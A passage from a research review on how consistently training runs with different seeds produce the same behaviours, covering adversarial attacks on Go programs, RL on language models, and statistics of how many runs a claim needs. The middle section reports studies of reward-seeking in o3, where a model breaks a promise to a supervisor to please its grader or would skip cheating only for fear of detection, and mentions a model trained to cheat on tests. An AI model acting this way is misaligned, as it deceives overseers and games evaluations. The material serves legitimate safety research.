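The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round version, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Attacks that work on a lightly defended program may therefore fail on a better-defended one unless the attacker has much more computing power.

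### A different type of network

The Go programs first found to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. If this explanation is right, a vision transformer should have less trouble with ring-shaped groups, because it can relate distant points directly.

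Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer from scratch, using only games it played against itself. With enough search, it reached roughly the level of top human players. The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An adversary trained further against the transformer won 78%, even though the transformer used 128 times as much search.

The second figure shows that the transformer had much the same weakness and that the original attack was poorly suited to it, so the first figure alone would have made changing the network look like a nearly complete fix. The weakness can therefore occur without convolutional layers, although a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid it.

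Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that alternates between the two kinds of layer. Both played the original adversary from 24 opening positions that already contained rings. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.4% of the time and the mixed network 23.9% of the time.

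*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reports that the adversary played 30 games from each opening, or 720 in total. The reported margins of error, a little over 3 percentage points, assume that all 720 games are independent, although many begin from the same position. They also don't include variation from retraining. With one network of each type, part of the improvement could be due to the seed. The mixed network might also do worse against an adversary trained specifically to beat it, as the pure transformer did.

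### The task, the data or the weights?

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely common cause of the ring weakness. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same habits and weaknesses, so if it can't exploit a ring, it doesn't learn to defend one. The researchers suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might help, but they did not test this.

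The results from Ju and colleagues are some evidence that self-play is not the whole explanation. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, and it still lost most of its games from ring positions. The comparison with KataGo is inexact because their network was much smaller and the adversary started with the ring already in place. Large rings may be rare in both human games and self-play. If so, both kinds of training would give a network little experience with them, much as the loading robots had little experience of a human near the edge of the map.

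Some weaknesses may come from the task, whatever the agent's experience. *When Actions Disappear (2026)* studied adversaries that remove some of an agent's legal moves in poker and other games. The attacks worked across five algorithms and seven environments, and transferred between agents. One of the algorithms was tabular Q-learning, which stores its value estimates in a table instead of a neural network, so the weakness can't be specific to neural networks. In the poker variants, choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531.

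That result is less informative about learned flaws than the Go experiments are. Any player, however well trained, would do worse after losing its best moves at crucial moments. But a human amateur can easily defend a ring, so this weakness is not an unavoidable part of playing Go.

A combination of the two explanations fits the Go and robot results best. Gaps in the training data can leave every run of a setup without practice in the same kind of situation, and each run's weights then determine how the agent behaves in it. This would explain why people could beat many Go programs with one general strategy, while a trained adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo but only a few percent against the others. It would also explain why five robots with the same gap in their training failed to different degrees.

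On this account, a retrained KataGo would probably have trouble with rings, but the existing adversary might beat it much less often. None of these studies tested this. The other Go programs differ from KataGo in more than their seed, and the defended versions of KataGo all descend from its official training run or from one of its checkpoints. Retraining at full scale would be very expensive, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the 2022 network took the equivalent of about 21,700 days on a single high-end graphics card. Their transformer took 563, so comparing several seeds would be more realistic at that scale.

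A common weakness may also have different causes inside different networks. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for a board position with a ring to its activations after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations were similar until layer 26, where a few channels differed strongly. Defensive training changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests they are involved in the mistake. The researchers examined only KataGo, so Leela Zero and the transformer may misjudge rings for other reasons. A repair that targeted those channels might have no counterpart in the other two programs, although all three lose to the same strategy.

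## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Maze, Atari and Go agents typically start training from random weights, but a language model usually starts reinforcement learning with most of its abilities. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a large body of text, and often train it further on example answers, before they reward it for its own answers. If several runs start from the same checkpoint, they begin with the same features, attention heads and behaviors. The seed changes only the order of the tasks, the answers the model samples and, in many projects, the initial weights of an adapter.

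An adapter is a set of small matrices that developers train while freezing the original weights. In LoRA, the most common design, the adapter adds nothing to the network's output at first, so runs with different adapter seeds still start out behaving identically.

Reinforcement learning also tends to change a pretrained model only slightly. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites analyses in which reinforcement learning altered a small subset of the weights and narrowed the range of the model's outputs. According to *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an online summary of recent research, about 80% of the weights typically stay the same during reinforcement learning, compared with about 20% during training on example answers.

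All this suggests that two runs from one checkpoint should be more alike than two Atari agents, but training can still magnify small differences in behaviour.

### How training magnifies a habit

Suppose a model can complete a task in two ways that earn the same reward, and fails otherwise. Call the probabilities of the two ways $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the probability of failure $p_0$. For the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable score per option, following the gradient of the expected reward gives

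$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=p_0\,(p_1-p_2).$$

The more common way therefore becomes increasingly dominant for as long as the model sometimes fails, even though both ways earn the same reward. If the model starts out using the first way 10% of the time and the second 5%, then by the time it succeeds 95% of the time, it uses the first about 86% of the time and the second about 9%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 10:1.

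The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this effect for any aspect of behaviour that the reward ignores, such as whether a model feels happy or distressed while completing a coding task.

Runs from one checkpoint all start with the same 10% and 5%, so training should mostly strengthen the same habit in each. If the two ways were almost equally common at the start, the answers sampled in the first few updates could determine which one becomes dominant, much as early data can determine the outcome for an agent close to the tipping point of a superposition trap.

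### Three runs with the same reward

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured how much a model's written reasoning affects what it does, and repeated the training with three seeds. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation, reasons in writing, and then either speaks or stays silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time.

They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that needs no separate estimate of value. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

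$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every answer in the group receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Mendi and Bent compared two rewards. The first was 1 for a correct decision. The second was 1.3 if the decision was correct and cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. This second reward was meant to encourage the model to rely on its reasoning.

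To measure this reliance after training, they cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how often the decision changed. As a control, they replaced the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. Before reinforcement learning, the irrelevant text changed 40.3% of decisions and the half-finished reasoning changed 27.7%. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that the model keeps its original decision more often with half of its real reasoning than with irrelevant text, so the content of the reasoning affects the decision.

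| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus reliance on reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With the first reward, the gap changed sign between seeds, and each of the three values was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent treated the test conversations as the sample (p = 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025). The second run alone would have been solid evidence that the content of the reasoning did not help to preserve the decision, and the third alone would have been even stronger evidence that it did. More test conversations would have strengthened the evidence for both conclusions.

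The comparison between rewards depends just as much on which runs are used. Pairing one run from each reward gives nine comparisons. The second reward looks better in six, the first in two, and one is a tie. The means differ by 0.056, but the standard error of that difference, based on the spread between runs, is about 0.054. Mendi and Bent concluded that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards.

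A shortage of useful prompts may explain part of the variation. In the original settings, all the sampled answers agreed for about 15 of every 16 prompts. Each update used 16 prompts, so the model could learn from only about one prompt per update, and a run had only 150 updates. The sampling affected which prompts were useful. Mendi and Bent tried larger groups and more varied sampling, which raised the usable signal five- to tenfold but did not improve the decisions. Measuring the dependence gap over several seeds with these settings would show whether a stronger signal makes runs agree.

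Probes on the model's activations could barely predict the decision before the reasoning began, but predicted it almost perfectly by the end. This pattern appeared at similar layers in the original model and in one trained model for each reward. The point at which probes can predict the decision may therefore be more consistent across training runs than the reasoning's influence on the decision, but testing this properly would require probing all six trained models.

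### Similar scores do not settle the matter

Studies that compare only scores are more reassuring. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to improve machine-learning programs with diagnostic tools, such as one that checks a dataset for missing values. Some agents received a reward only for the final result. Others also received a reward called SPICE for each tool call, based on how much more likely the call would have been if the model had seen a summary of a correct solution. Yu and colleagues did three training runs with each reward, changing the task order and the sampled answers between runs.

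In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) trained research agents that split a question into a growing network of smaller searches. One group learned from the final result alone. For the other group, they halved the credit for searches that did not feed into the answer and penalised badly formed plans. They trained three runs of each kind, changing the order of the data and the adapter's initial weights.

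| Study | Reward | Mean success | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Final result | 47.9% | 1.0 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Final result plus SPICE | 68.7% | 0.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Final result | 46.0% | 1.2 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Adjusted credit and penalties | 49.6% | 1.0 points |

Liu and colleagues' figures come from a 150-question test, where a standard deviation of one point is about one and a half questions. Their agents varied by at most 1.5 points on two other tests, and the simpler agents they trained for comparison varied by up to 3.0.

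The benefit of SPICE is about 20 times the variation between seeds, so it is very unlikely to come from a lucky run. The benefit of the adjusted credit is smaller but also held up across seeds. Liu and colleagues used a single seed for some secondary comparisons, and they acknowledge that the smaller differences there could be noise.

By contrast, Mendi and Bent's dependence gap had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the three runs with the first reward, although the gap was only 12.6 points before training. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning pushes every run towards a higher score, but a reward for correct decisions does not depend on how the model reaches them. Runs can then come to differ in ways that do not affect the reward. The second reward also encouraged reliance on reasoning, and the standard deviation of the gap was only 2.4 points. This fits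 the explanation, but with three runs per reward, chance would produce a difference in spread this large about one time in eight.

A single study can also have strong evidence about scores but weak evidence about mechanisms. Yu and colleagues hid the results of tool calls to test whether their agents used them. This lowered success by 14.8 points for an agent trained with SPICE and by 1.6 points for one trained on the final result alone. This large difference appears to rest on one trained agent per reward. The three SPICE runs had very similar scores, but that does not show that they all relied on the tools to the same extent.

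### Reward-seeking during one run of o3

Researchers studying the largest models have had to rely on a single run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether o3 was learning to do what its users and developers wanted or to give the answers its grader, an automated process, would score highly.

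They call the second tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward by unintended actions. As an example of reward-seeking without reward-hacking, Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because a grader might notice.

The two motives normally lead to the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

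| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A broader test used harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just more easily swayed by any document.

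The evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour is strong within each checkpoint. The two copies had the same starting weights, and with about 300 trials per condition, the margin of error on the 87% is around 4 points. However, the early and late checkpoints come from one run, so comparing them shows that the tendency grew as that run continued, but not how often it would grow if OpenAI repeated the run with other seeds.

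Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. So the effect of training on reward-seeking isn't unique to o3, but this is again a comparison of individual models.

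In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend seen in o3. This result counts against a claim that reinforcement learning makes every language model a reward-seeker. It doesn't cast doubt on what happened in the o3 run, because Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its pretraining, its tasks and much else.

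Interpretability findings about a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour may depend on the training method as well as the behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 small models that other researchers had taught hidden decision rules by training them on example answers. They retrained each one from the same base model, using pairs of better and worse answers instead. This was not reinforcement learning, but the comparison is useful because both versions of each model followed the same rule. The new versions tended to keep more of their general abilities. Where those abilities improved most, the rule also became easier to detect with the logit lens, a tool that translates a layer's activations into the words they favour.

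### Which traits should recur

If researchers can't afford to retrain a model like o3, a theory of which traits spread during training would be a partial substitute. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be how strongly a sampled answer shows some trait, and let $w$ be the probability of that answer after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

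$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The first term is selection, which spreads the trait if answers that show it become more likely. The second is transmission, a change in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. For example, if 20% of answers have a trait and an update makes each of them 10% more likely, selection raises the share to 22%. A trait can spread just because it tends to occur in successful answers, even if it doesn't help the model succeed.

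The study tested this on school mathematics problems, using features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 as the traits. The researchers trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same features and the second term was zero. Over 20 updates, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, though the size and timing of the change varied between features.

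That initial correlation depends on the starting checkpoint and the tasks, so every run of a setup shares it. This is a reason to expect seeds to agree on the direction of change for traits that clearly correlate with reward, and to differ more on traits that barely do. A good test would be to calculate the correlations once, at the shared checkpoint, and compare them with how the traits change in, say, ten runs.

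Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common. It is meant to test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about these pressures, and to find out which pressures spread misaligned traits.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to predict that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. One likely reason is that a trick suited to one kind of task earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor.

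If the prediction is right, broad strategies should also recur more reliably across seeds than narrow tricks. Many environments would reinforce a broad strategy, so luck in any one of them would matter less, while whether a model learns a narrow trick might depend on a few sampled answers. The prediction might also help explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, if one had more varied training than the other. Nobody has yet tested either idea by retraining a large model several times.

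### Models pretrained from different seeds

Two models no longer share a starting point if developers also pretrain them separately. MultiBERTs (2021) is a set of 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training text. The models generally developed in very similar ways, although a few runs were outliers.

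McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for similarity at a finer level. He trained five tiny transformers, with about 104,000 parameters each, to check whether sequences of brackets were properly matched. To make comparison easier, he gave all five the same input and output weights and let only the layers in between vary. He then reordered and rotated the parts of four of the networks to match the first as closely as possible, and compared the results with standards he had fixed in advance:

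| Comparison with the first network | Standard | Result for the four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in output (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | Three passed, and the fourth reached 0.00019 |
| Largest average squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.30, so none passed |
| Correlation between the effects of disabling matching parts | Above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69, so none passed |

The last row matters most for interpretability. Even after alignment, the damage from disabling a part of one network only roughly predicted the damage from disabling the corresponding part of another, although both networks did the task equally well.

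McCann argues that the networks nevertheless compute the same thing in different coordinates. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one network and applied it to another's activations. It did worse than simply guessing the average activation every time. He then looked for the rotation $R$ that best lined up the two networks' activations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, on the same inputs:

$$R=\arg\min_{O}\|A_2O-A_1\|,$$

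where $O$ can be any rotation or reflection. With this correction, the autoencoder accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the tiny networks and 85% to 99% in nine separately pretrained Pythia models with 70 million parameters.

These high figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the tiny networks, the autoencoder still accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance when McCann gave it random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations. Successful reconstruction may therefore show only that two sets of activations have similar averages and correlations.

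A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same inputs in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two models was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Even then, only 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So a rotation removes much of the apparent difference between seeds, but a feature found in one model often has no close match in another.

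McCann found that coordinates also shift within a single run. An autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint of one Pythia model failed on the final checkpoint until he applied a rotation. Pretraining changes a model far more than reinforcement learning usually does, so two reinforcement learning runs that start from the same pretrained checkpoint may need little or no correction.

### Carrying a tool to another model

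Armstrong and colleagues transferred tools using linear maps, which can turn or reflect activations as a rotation does, but can also stretch them and connect layers of different widths. They worked with 11 models from five families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and tried all 110 combinations of source and target models.

One of their tools was a refusal direction. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Another was a correctness direction, which picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They measured the share of the target's own effect that the transferred tool reproduced:

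$$R=\frac{E_{\text{transferred}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result without any tool, and $E_{\text{own}}$ is the result with a tool built in the target itself.

| Tool | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map also fitted on prompts like those the tool deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness, science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness, common misconceptions | 77% | 98% |

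The extra prompts needed no labels from the target model, and 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough for refusal. Random directions reproduced at most 1% of the refusal effect, so disturbing the model in general doesn't explain the results. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems transferred 2%.

The maps fail when their training prompts don't exercise the part of the network that the tool uses. Armstrong and colleagues express this as a coverage score between 0 and 1. Suppose a tool points along one of the main directions in which the source's activations vary. If $s^2$ is the total squared variation of the training prompts along that direction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that keeps the map's weights small, the score is

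$$c=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}.$$

If there is no variation in that direction, the score is 0 and the map removes the tool completely. If $s^2=9\lambda$, the score is 0.9. In practice, refusal directions that scored at least 0.95 kept 99% of their effect on average, while those that scored below 0.8 kept 4%.

The map saves little work for refusal, because the same 32 prompts would be enough to build a refusal direction in the target model from scratch. Its success is more interesting as evidence that different models handle refusal in corresponding ways.

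The averages are not evidence that every model contains the mechanism, because they leave out models in which the target's own tool didn't work. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. They also excluded two of the 11 models for the science questions because a correctness direction built in those models improved their answers too little or not at all. These exclusions make sense for someone who wants to reuse a tool, but an estimate of how widely a finding holds has to count the excluded models too.

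The study also used five analysis seeds, which changed the prompts used to build the tools and fit the maps but not the 11 models. No one has repeated the experiment on models that differ only in their training seed. Mendi and Bent's six runs would be a good place to start, because all six came from one checkpoint, yet the effect of reasoning on their decisions varied widely.

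## How many training runs a claim needs

Mendi and Bent's three training runs with the same reward gave conflicting results on whether a language model's reasoning helped preserve its decisions, and more test conversations could not have resolved the conflict. A claim about a training setup needs a sample of training runs to estimate how often the finding would hold across all the runs the setup could produce.

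Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a rat, and an algorithm with fixed hyperparameters to a subspecies. A biologist has to test many rats to describe the subspecies. The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. One run can show that a behaviour is possible, but it takes more runs to show that most or nearly all runs share it, or that one algorithm produces it more often than another.

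### What counts as one run

Ten checkpoints from one run still count as one run, because they share a history. Researchers therefore need to choose one checkpoint per run, using a rule they set before seeing the results. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's performance can rise and fall during training, so the final checkpoint may be much worse than an earlier one. If researchers used the final checkpoint for some runs and the best for others, they could mistake the effect of this choice for a difference between runs.

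Runs can also share a starting model. All three of Yu and colleagues' SPICE runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they are evidence only about reinforcement learning from that model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes ten runs for most conditions, each from a different base model. But each run has the same seed as its base model, so the design can't separate the effect of the base model's seed from that of the reinforcement learning seed.

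A finding's prevalence also depends on which runs are counted. Huang and colleagues, for example, attacked only Atari agents from successful runs. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping failures when describing an algorithm. In one simple environment, a few of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff straight away. Researchers have good reasons to study only competent agents, but readers need to know how many runs they left out.

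### Findings that hold in every run

Suppose that a finding has prevalence $p$ and that the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs show it is $p^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the lowest prevalence that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p^n=0.05,\qquad p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all showing the finding | Prevalence is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
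| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Three matching runs are compatible with a finding that holds in fewer than half of all runs. Five are just enough to support a claim that most runs share the finding. All 100 of the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained preferred a yellow gem to a blue line, which puts the share of runs with that preference at 97% or more.

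The calculation assumes that researchers decided what to look for before examining the runs. In interpretability, they usually choose the finding after studying the first network, and almost any network has some peculiarity worth reporting, so that network shouldn't count towards the total. Taufeeque and colleagues found the kernels that extend paths in one Sokoban network and then in four others. The calculation gives a prevalence of at least 47% from the four later networks, and including the first would raise that minimum to 55%.

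Exceptions raise the number of runs considerably. The next table gives the smallest number that supports each claim at 95% confidence:

| Claim | No exceptions | One exception | Two exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of runs | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 90% of runs | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% of runs | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% of runs | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Nine matching runs out of ten imply a prevalence of 61% or more, so they are good evidence that a finding holds in most runs, but not that it holds in nearly all of them.

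### Finding rare variants

If a variant occurs in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of missing it in all $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once,

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}.$$

If a variant occurs in one run in 500, researchers need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 512 runs, the number in the largest experiment with maze agents, the chance is 64%. With ten runs, it is 2%.

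Seeing a variant once is weak evidence of how common it is. If one run in 512 shows it, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.005% to 1.1%, or one run in 20,000 to one in 92. Agent-439 was the only maze agent of its kind, so the true rate of such agents could be anywhere in that range.

Failing to find a mechanism in a few networks is weak evidence that other runs lack it. If researchers find no sign of a dangerous mechanism in three networks, it could still be present in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. With ten networks, the limit is 26%.

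In PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of their DQN runs performed very badly. A sample of ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time, and the algorithm would then look better and more consistent than it is. Patterson and colleagues judged about 20 runs enough to reveal the variation in this case, but 20 runs would still miss the bad ones 36% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one bad run requires 59 runs.

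### Comparing two algorithms

To claim that a finding is more common with algorithm A than with algorithm B, researchers need runs of both. Fisher's exact test is suitable when each run either shows the finding or doesn't. It gives the probability that chance alone would divide the positive results at least this unevenly between the algorithms.

Suppose that all three A runs show the finding and none of the three B runs do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are positive. If the algorithm makes no difference, all 20 are equally likely, and two of them separate the algorithms completely, one in each direction. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With $n$ runs of each algorithm, perfect separation gives

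$$p=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

Three runs per algorithm can therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however clear the result looks. Four can, but only with perfect separation, which is unlikely unless the algorithms differ enormously. The last two columns below give the chance of a significant result for two examples of real differences in prevalence:

| Runs per algorithm | p-value for perfect separation | Chance of detecting 80% against 20% | Chance of detecting 90% against 50% |
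|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 17% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 38% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 64% | 30% |
| 20 | Far below 0.00001 | 96% | 74% |

With one run of each algorithm, as in Halvagal and colleagues' main comparison of DQN and PPO, the p-value is always 1. Five runs of each would usually be too few to detect even the difference between 80% and 20%, so a non-significant result from so few runs is not evidence that two algorithms are alike.

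Measuring how strongly each run shows a finding can reduce the number of runs a claim needs. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, all three SPICE runs outscored all three runs with the ordinary reward. They also did so on tasks unlike those in training, where the SPICE runs succeeded 47% to 49% of the time and the others 42% to 44%. If we record only whether each run was in the top half, the p-value is 0.10. A t-test, which uses the scores themselves, gives about 0.004. But a t-test assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and three runs are too few to check that.

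### The debate about scores

Researchers have argued for years about how many seeds an experiment needs, mostly when comparing scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the random seed. They split the agents into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016.

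This result shows that two groups of five runs can look different, but not how often that happens. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in any set of ten, some of those splits will produce groups that look different. Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose their split.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between runs of the same algorithm. They first compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds per group, and got a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With five runs per group, a common test based on the bootstrap (resampling the observed results) found a significant difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal variances,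 came closer to 5%.

They also showed how a small study can miss a real difference. When they compared two ways of exploring using five runs of each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the p-value was 0.1. They calculated that five runs of each would miss a difference that large 51% of the time, and ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time. When they used ten, the p-value was 0.0037.

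Calculations like this depend on the between-run variance, which a small pilot study often underestimates. In another example from Colas and colleagues, a five-run pilot could easily underestimate the variance by enough to suggest 7 runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which would exceed the entire budget of many projects.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Published comparisons typically used 3 to 10 runs, but they found that reliably estimating an algorithm's median score across games took 50 to 100. They considered that many runs impractical for most projects, since even five runs on the full set of more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

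They proposed getting more out of a few runs by reporting intervals instead of single numbers and averaging only the middle half of the scores. Patterson and colleagues accept this average for combining very easy and very hard games, but object to using it to get by with fewer runs on a single task, because it discards catastrophic failures. The objection is even stronger for interpretability, since an unusual run may be the one that most needs explaining.

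In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. They ran every combination of eight algorithms and 14 small environments about 334,000 times and used the results to approximate the algorithms' true performance. Bootstrap confidence intervals were often unreliable with fewer than 100 runs per combination, and finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands. They advise researchers to present small comparisons as examples of what can happen, and to put more effort into experiments on how an algorithm works.

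These numbers don't apply directly to interpretability, because ranking eight similar algorithms is much harder than showing that most runs of one algorithm share a mechanism. But a handful of runs can easily mislead, and recent work still provides examples. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds in eight environments. In two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to give similar results while the other 17 varied more. The benchmark's main results use ten seeds.

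Ten is also the minimum in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), which recommends 30 or more for small effects. For language models, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, calculates the number of runs per method as

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, $z_\alpha+z_\beta$ is about 2.8. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points, an improvement of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99.

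The number of runs needed also depends on which property researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a model trained to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between runs, so detecting the study's improvements of 6.3 and 3.2 points would take about 11 and 40 runs per method, respectively. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, and at similar length. This stability is promising but not established, because three matching runs only support the claim that at least 37% of runs would behave this way.

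### When runs are expensive

A smaller version of the task can make large samples practical. Training 1,500 agents on one graphics processor would take about six weeks in the simplified maze, at 40 minutes per agent, but almost seven years in the original maze, at 40 hours per agent. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* lists more than 1,500 reinforcement learning runs, all on workstation graphics cards. In the largest block, the researchers repeated seven conditions under 12 changes to the training recipe, with ten runs each time, to check whether their results depended on the recipe as well as the seed.

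It is hard to know which results from small models carry over to the full-sized system. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes programming models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each trained with three seeds under three conditions. Scores varied more between runs of the smaller model (a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 percentage points, against 0.5 or less for the larger), but the conditions ranked in the same order for both. Results from the smaller model would therefore have correctly shown which condition worked best for the larger one, but overstated how much its scores varied between runs. These scores can't show whether small models are also a good guide to how common internal mechanisms are in larger ones.

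A claim also needs fewer runs when results vary less between them. Verma found that training with weights stored at lower precision cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the runs required for one comparison from 56 to six or seven. But lower precision is a different training setup, so those runs are not direct evidence about full-precision training.

Using published collections of trained networks takes much less compute than training new ones. If a finding held in all 25 MultiBERTs models, we could be 95% confident that its prevalence is at least 89%. For a finding that held in all ten seeds of a Pythia model, that lower bound would be 74%. The Atari Model Zoo has as few as three runs for some combinations of game and algorithm, and a finding that held in all three would have a lower bound of only 37%. Users also need to check whether the publishers left out failed runs.

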